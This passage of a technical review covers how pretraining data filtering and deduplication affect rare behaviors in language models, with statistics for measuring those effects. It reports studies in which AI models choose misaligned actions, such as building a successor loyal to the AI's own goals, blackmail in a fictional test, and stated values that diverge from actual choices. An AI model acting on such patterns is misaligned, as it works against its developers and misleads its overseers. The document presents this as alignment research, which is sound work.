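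A search for shared wording also misses any document that taught the model the same lesson in different words. To establish cause, researchers would have to remove or add the documents and retrain the model, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia. Farid and colleagues say that their matches don't show which documents produced a judgment.

### Changing the share of text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of experiment on text about how AI systems behave, which is a rare class of text. The web contains many stories and articles in which an AI deceives people or resists being shut down. A model trained to act as an AI assistant might learn from them what an AI is expected to do.

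The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a final stage of pretraining with more carefully chosen data. They compared four versions:

- The unfiltered model trained on the ordinary corpus.
- The filtered model trained without documents that a blocklist flagged for discussing AI or portraying other intelligent non-human beings negatively. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which the researchers replaced with repeats of the remaining text.
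- A third model trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI does the wrong thing.
- A fourth trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faces the same kinds of situations and does the right thing.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers wrote synthetic documents for the situations in 2,671 questions based on articles, with about 2,800 good examples per question. They wrote none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against what its developers or users want.

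| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a slight preference for the aligned action. The good examples gave the fourth model a strong preference for it, which carried over to situations the synthetic documents didn't cover. However, both sets of questions had the same format and came from the same language model, so the textbook questions are a fairly easy test of generalization.

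The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker. Adding them raised the misaligned share by six percentage points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions. Filtering helped more, but the blocklist also removed neutral and positive writing about AI. The experiment had no control model trained with a random 9.3% of documents removed, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

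Filtering alone improved behavior here, but in *Safety Pretraining* it made models comply with more harmful requests. The two studies removed different text and measured different things. In both, adding examples of good behavior worked much better than deleting bad ones.

### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning, with about 150,000 safety examples, and the same preference training, with about 26,000. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. This gap of 25 points was down from 36 before this training. The model trained on bad examples was also less misaligned than the unfiltered model after this training, which is similar to Li and colleagues' finding that training on toxic text can make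 toxicity easier to remove.

Timing mattered less than one might expect. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of pretraining led to a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when eleven times as much text was spread throughout. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 47% with the late addition and to 45% with the text spread throughout. A developer who had accidentally filtered out this kind of text could therefore probably restore most of its effect by adding it late in training.

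Later work found that the benefit depends heavily on the training that follows. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents, then on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. Good examples still helped on Tice and colleagues' questions, though less. When tested as agents, models trained on good examples, bad examples or neither had about the same average score. OpenAI left out safety training, so the results don't show how the documents would combine with it.

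Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, reported better results at Anthropic. They trained on documents about the principles the company wants its Claude models to follow and stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%, and improvements from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The documents explained the reasons for good choices as well as showing them, which may account for some of the difference from OpenAI's result, but the two companies also used different models and tests.

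Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed that a small amount of later data can reverse such training. They invented a shipping business and trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a charter for assigning crews fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. When the fair crew was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the decisions with ones that favored the cheapest crew lowered this to 13%. The model still described and endorsed the charter about as often when asked, so its stated values were a poor guide to its choices.

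### Compassion and later training

The subject of later training can matter even if it has no obvious connection to the value. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 coding examples. The table shows their scores on English questions about animals and wider moral uncertainty.

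| Later training | Compassion for animals | Moral uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| General helpfulness | 35.7% | 46.4% |
| Coding | 65.2% | 71.9% |

With reinforcement learning, helpfulness training also left compassion scores lower (15.4%) than coding training did (30.3%). After fine-tuning, the difference in compassion also appeared in other languages, although all the later training was in English. The difference on moral uncertainty disappeared when the test included Malay and Hindi.

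Seawell and colleagues conclude that helpfulness training weakens compassion learned earlier. Another explanation is that helpfulness training made the answers worse in general. Scores on wider moral questions also fell, and scores on the compassion test's control questions fell by 33 points. The main comparison doesn't include a Llama model trained without the compassion texts, so it can't show whether the model lost what it learned from those texts or moral reasoning it already had. The English compassion test also had only 30 questions.

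### Could pruning remove the exceptions?

Most moral rules have exceptions. Opening someone else's mail is usually wrong, but it's fine for an executor settling a dead person's affairs. If a rule appears often on the web and its exceptions each appear rarely, pruning could leave a model that applies the rule too rigidly. This argument depends on four premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

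1. *Common judgments appear in many documents and each exception in few.* This is plausible, but none of these studies counted them. People may even write more about exceptions, because nobody needs advice on an obvious case. The Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues used received over 22,000 different dilemmas in six months. A particular exception could still be rare among them.

2. *Pruning removes exceptions that the remaining text doesn't replace.* Sampling arithmetic shows that this can happen to any small class, and contrast pairs can look like duplicates to an embedding model. But removing copies could also help exceptions, if people copy the standard rule more often. No one has measured which effect is larger for moral text.

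3. *A model can't work out the missing exception from other text.* The evidence is mixed. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's rules out of the fine-tuning examples. Training on documents about the whole charter raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to only 53%, and the gain was smaller when the documents described them without showing anyone following them. On the other hand, the probe that transferred to a new type of sentence suggests that models can combine familiar ideas into unfamiliar moral distinctions.

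4. *Later training doesn't repair the loss.* This is the most doubtful premise. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on just 3 million tokens of careful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. Its rate of misbehavior in tests fell from 22% to about 1%, although in the tests the AI itself faced the dilemma. A developer might restore the ability to handle exceptions in a similar way, but these tests didn't measure that.

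Pruning could increase the share of documents that describe exceptions to a moral rule while reducing their number. Suppose 1,000 documents discuss opening other people's mail. Of these, 950 say it is wrong, and 50 describe ten kinds of exception, with five documents for each kind. Removing copies leaves 500 documents, including all 50 exceptions, so their share doubles from 5% to 10%. If semantic deduplication then keeps a tenth of the remaining documents without regard to their moral point, an average of 45 statements of the rule and five exceptions survive.

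The exceptions still make up 10% of the documents, but each kind has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of disappearing, so pruning would remove about six of the ten kinds. A developer who checked only the share of exceptions would think that pruning had helped. The effect on the model depends on whether it can learn from the surviving kinds that rules about mail have exceptions, and recognize new exceptions.

The form of the remaining text may also matter. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned an early OLMo-2 checkpoint on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on writing by Darwin. Probe accuracy was almost the same in all three cases, at 74–75%, but it took less random noise to disrupt the moral distinction in the model trained on repeated statements. After a correction for the overall scale of the activity, the difference between that model and the one trained on fables was only barely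 statistically significant. This is weak evidence that repeating a rule many times doesn't replace training on varied cases.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained models on moral text pruned to different degrees. A direct test would apply semantic deduplication to one web corpus at several similarity cutoffs, such as 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. Before training a model on each version, researchers would check that the cutoffs remove only one text from some moral contrast pairs.

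Every model would train on the same number of tokens, so a stricter cutoff would make it repeat documents more often, which could change its behavior by itself. Each filtered dataset would therefore need a control cut to the same size by deleting documents at random. Another version could use the strictest cutoff but restore the deleted halves of contrast pairs and remove an equal amount of other text. If the model's judgment recovered, the loss of those halves would be the likely cause of its decline.

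The test should use new contrast pairs and count a pair as correct only if the model judges both cases correctly. A model that always applies the usual rule gets half of the individual cases right but none of the pairs, so an average over individual cases could hide the predicted failure. Random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right.

Researchers using natural moral text can't know what else in the corpus might teach the same exception. They could therefore also plant an invented set of rules, as Baines and colleagues did, with some exceptions appearing once and others 10 or 100 times before deduplication. Testing each model before and after identical post-training would show whether a loss lasts. If stricter cutoffs lowered pair accuracy more than random deletion did, and the gap remained after post-training, developers would have good reason to protect moral edge cases during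 pretraining. If post-training closed the gap, adding the exceptions during post-training would be simpler.

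## Model size and how to measure the effect of a curation step

Researchers would probably run an experiment like this on small models first, because training large models on several versions of a corpus is expensive. But a filter that helps a small model can harm a large one, so researchers who rely on small-model results can choose the wrong filter.

### When no filter works best

Mohri and colleagues measured how much text each part of the DCLM pipeline keeps. They also asked which version of the corpus would give the best model with unlimited compute. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's 240-trillion-token pool and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. They trained each model for longer and longer, repeating the text as needed, until the gains leveled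 off or they ran out of compute.

The model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on unfiltered text than on text from the English, repetition, common-word or combined heuristic filters, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. For models with 330 million parameters or more, training on unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than training on any of the five filtered versions. Larger models reached this point after fewer training steps.

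The full DCLM pipeline was at a disadvantage in this comparison because 2.1% of 670 million tokens is only about 14 million. But the unfiltered sample still did better than 100 million tokens of DCLM text when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

The researchers also tested deliberate junk by adding web pages with their words in random order, up to eight times the amount of original text. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with the scrambled pages than without them, except at the largest amount. A scrambled page about France still contains "France" and "Paris", so a model can learn that the words are related.

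To predict what would happen with the whole pool, Mohri and colleagues measured how much training a model needs before unfiltered text beats heuristically filtered text. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens, and ten through 10 billion. They extrapolated to the pool's 240 trillion tokens and got about 10³⁰ operations, whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the pool.

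Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so assuming 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes through the pool. Assuming four passes instead implies about 170 trillion parameters. Both forecasts extend a trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any the researchers tested.

For comparison, the paper puts the largest recent pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cites a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶, which is a thousandth of the forecast. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important while compute is limited.

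### What this means for rare behaviors

The experiments measured loss on three kinds of text and accuracy on three easy tests of science and common sense. They didn't measure refusals, toxic output or hazardous knowledge, and the models had no post-training. So a lower average loss on unfiltered text doesn't show that the model is safer, or that it learned more from any rare class of text.

Removing the filter increases the variety of documents in a rare class but reduces the total number of exposures to them. The DCLM pipeline shrinks the pool by a factor of about 63. Suppose it keeps 50,000 of a million documents in the class. A model trained on 240 trillion tokens of filtered text then trains on each of those documents about 63 times, for about 3.2 million exposures. A model that trains once on the unfiltered pool, which is also 240 trillion tokens, has only a million exposures, but to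 20 times as many different documents.

Mohri and colleagues explain the role of model size with a simple linear model that has room for only r independent tasks. The lowest error it can reach, apart from unavoidable noise, is:

error = Σ σⱼ², over all tasks j > r

Here σⱼ is the strength of task j, ranked from strongest to weakest. If the tasks have unrelated outputs and differ only in how often they appear, σⱼ² is proportional to task j's frequency. For example, a corpus might consist of 59% articles, 30% conversations, 10% spam and 1% refusals. A model that can learn only three tasks would learn refusals only if the spam were removed, while a model that can learn four would learn them all without a filter. The paper doesn't apply its theory to rare behaviors, but this effect of removing spam resembles Gu and colleagues' account of competition for capacity.

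A second calculation in the paper shows when a filter corrects wrong answers. If a fraction p of the relevant training examples give the right answer, and the filter keeps a fraction a of the right examples and b of the wrong ones, the model's probability of the right answer becomes:

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) · b/a)

The filter helps only if b is smaller than a. If p is already 0.9, keeping right examples at twice the rate of wrong ones (a = 0.2, b = 0.1) raises p only to 0.95. A filter with a = 0.05 and b = 0.1 lowers it to 0.82.

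The web seems to be mostly right about academic facts. The researchers matched web pages to questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In every subject, supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least ten to one. This may not hold for behavior. If most replies to harmful requests on the web are compliant, a filter that mainly removes those replies can raise the share of refusals, as in the earlier example. The case against filtering is therefore weaker for behaviors that most web text gets wrong.

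### Choosing a filter with small models

*The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas et al., 2026) found that the effect of an educational filter can reverse as models grow. The study trained models with 240 million and one billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. On natural language inference, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, FineWeb-Edu, which is filtered for educational content, raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points over RefinedWeb in the smaller model but lowered it by 4.4 points in the larger one. The reversal was weaker but still present after instruction tuning.

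The filter raised scores on science questions by similar amounts in both models, 2.1 points in the smaller and 2.5 in the larger. A developer who tested only science would have missed the reversal. Fan and colleagues list safety among the areas they did not explore.

Small experiments are still useful for common abilities. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora and compared the corpora in pairs. In about 80% of pairs, the corpus that was better for models with 150 million parameters was also better for models with one billion. But results on some tests, such as one of social common sense, were hard to predict from any smaller model. The probability a small model assigned to the correct answer often predicted larger models' results better than its accuracy did.

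Training settings can also change the ranking of datasets. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM with a more strictly deduplicated version, using a model with 125 million parameters. DCLM did better at one learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the weights) but worse at a slightly higher one. The paper recommends training small models at a very low learning rate. This ranked 23 ways of preparing data in almost the same order as carefully tuned models with one billion parameters did.

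That solution may not work for rare behaviors, because the ranking uses average loss, and a model trained at a very low learning rate may not learn a rare fact at all. Small models have a similar problem at any learning rate. If a class is too rare for a small model to learn, deleting it changes nothing in the test, even if a larger model would have learned it.

Some formulas for predicting loss assume this problem away. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a single number for data quality, Q, to a standard formula:

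L = A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Model size and data quality appear in separate terms, so the formula ranks any two corpora the same way at every model size. Results from Mohri and colleagues and from Fan and colleagues contradict this.

Other effects also grow with size. Kazdan and colleagues found that repetition harms larger models more, and Rathi and Radford found that token filtering suppresses medical knowledge more strongly in larger models. A developer should therefore test a filter at three or more sizes and look at the trend. If the effect on a rare behavior is still changing at the largest size tested, the results are weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

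### Auditing the corpus

Counting rare documents before and after each curation step costs far less than training models. The simplest method is to read a random sample, but finding no examples in the sample doesn't prove there are none in the corpus. If a class has share q, the chance of missing it in n random documents is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three:

upper limit ≈ 3/n

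If 10,000 sampled documents contain no hits, hits could still make up as much as 0.03% of the corpus, at 95% confidence. In a corpus of a billion documents, that is 300,000 hits.

Stratified sampling uses the same reading time better. The developer divides the corpus into groups, or strata, samples each one separately, and combines the results:

q̂ = Σ Wₕ · q̂ₕ

Wₕ is the share of the corpus in stratum h, and q̂ₕ is the share of hits in the sample from that stratum. For example, a lightweight classifier might flag 1% of a billion documents as possible refusals. Reviewers read 5,000 flagged documents and find 250 refusals, then read 5,000 unflagged ones and find none. The estimated share of refusals in the corpus is 1% × 5% = 0.05%, or 500,000 documents.

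The estimate for the flagged stratum is fairly precise, at between about 440,000 and 560,000 refusals. The unflagged stratum adds more uncertainty. If reviewers find no refusals in a sample of 5,000 documents, the true share could still be as high as 0.06% by the rule of three, or almost 600,000 more refusals. Reviewers should therefore spend much of their time on documents the classifier did not flag, perhaps dividing them further by source, subject and length.

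A developer can also measure retention directly by marking several hundred known examples and following them through the pipeline. If 240 of 400 survive a step, the retention rate is 60%, give or take five percentage points. The examples must stay in the full corpus during deduplication, since whether a document survives depends on the other documents there. For moral edge cases, the audit should also count the kinds of exception that remain and the contrast pairs that still have both texts.

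### Training matched models

Researchers can audit the data to see what a curation step removed, but they have to train models to find out whether removing it changes the model's behavior. A fair comparison has to separate the effect of the curation step from other differences between the models.

| Possible difference | How it can mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | The model with more text trains for longer | Use the same token budget for every model |
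| Repeated passes | A smaller corpus repeats more often | Add a control corpus cut to the same size at random |
| Replacement text | New text teaches or weakens the behavior | Give the random control the same replacement text |
| Test overlap | A filter deletes pages that contain the test's answers | Search every corpus for test items and write new ones |
| Learning rate | One setting favors one corpus | Tune the rate separately for each corpus |
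| Random seed | Chance differences look like an effect | Repeat the whole training run with new seeds |

Training another model with the rare class restored to the filtered data shows how much of the filter's effect comes from removing that class, as in the proposed test on moral text.

Of the controls, repeating the runs takes the most compute, and small effects require many repeats. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation of accuracy between runs could be as high as two percentage points, even for models with one billion parameters. With that much variation and three runs per corpus, only gaps above about 4.5 points are statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, a developer would need about 63 runs per corpus. Many tests vary less, but the variation found here is a reason to doubt small differences between single models.

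When full training runs are too expensive, researchers can train several copies of the same partly trained model and vary only the last stretch of data, as Lu and colleagues did to study refusals. This method measures only the effect of data used late in training.

### How many prompts a rare behavior needs

A behavior that appears in one answer out of a hundred is expensive to measure. The standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of prompts each model needs:

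n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, uses the same approximation. The table shows how many prompts it takes to detect that a curation step has halved a behavior's rate.

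| Rates compared | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | about 47,000 |

Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing the difference between the models on each prompt, because some prompts are harder for both. About 1,600 prompts are enough if the 0.5% model fails only prompts that the 1% model also fails, but sharing prompts doesn't help if the models' failures are unrelated.

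Ten paraphrases of one request provide less information than ten different requests, so treating them as independent makes the standard error look too small. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the usual estimate, which is like having a ninth as many questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions along with all their paraphrases. It also tests the method on two samples from the same model, where it should find no difference, and checks that the method can detect changes known to be real.

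Developers who test many behaviors will find some differences by chance. Ten behaviors and four filters make 40 comparisons, and about two would appear significant at the 5% level even if no filter had any effect. Under Holm's correction, which evalci offers, the strongest result must be significant at the 0.125% level instead. More prompts can't replace more training runs. With 4,700 prompts, a developer can tell that two particular models differ, but the difference could still come from the random seed.

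### Choosing a correction

If an audit or experiment finds harm, a developer can correct it in several ways, which require different amounts of knowledge about the rare class.

| Correction | What the developer must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas, as in DRoP | Which documents belong to the class and how many to keep | Labeling errors misdirect the quota |
| Choosing survivors by description, as in FairDeDup | A description that embeddings can match | Embeddings may miss the decisive detail |
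| Exemptions for flagged documents | How to recognize the class | Unusual members may go unflagged |
| Adding text back late | What is missing, with examples or a way to write them | Covers only the cases the developer thought of |
| Softer weights, as in SoftDedup | Nothing about the class | Also keeps junk and dual-use text |

Exemptions are probably the best first choice for a class that a classifier can recognize, such as crisis-line notices or refusals, because false positives do little harm. Quotas need more accurate labels because false positives take up room meant for real examples.

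Adding text late in training suits a developer who can describe a behavior but can't reliably find it among billions of documents. Tice and colleagues found that adding text about well-behaved AI late worked nearly as well as spreading it throughout training. This approach may not work for moral exceptions that nobody has thought to list. Softer weights can preserve some of those exceptions because they don't require a list.

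Dual-use knowledge needs a maximum share rather than a minimum, and softer weights or DRoP's quotas could accidentally raise its share. A developer can apply the topic filter after these corrections to remove any dual-use text they restored.

Exemptions also have to apply at every step of the pipeline. If a refusal is exempt from the quality filter but not from semantic deduplication, deduplication may still delete it. The developer should attach the exemption to the document and run the audit again on the final training mix, including repeated documents.
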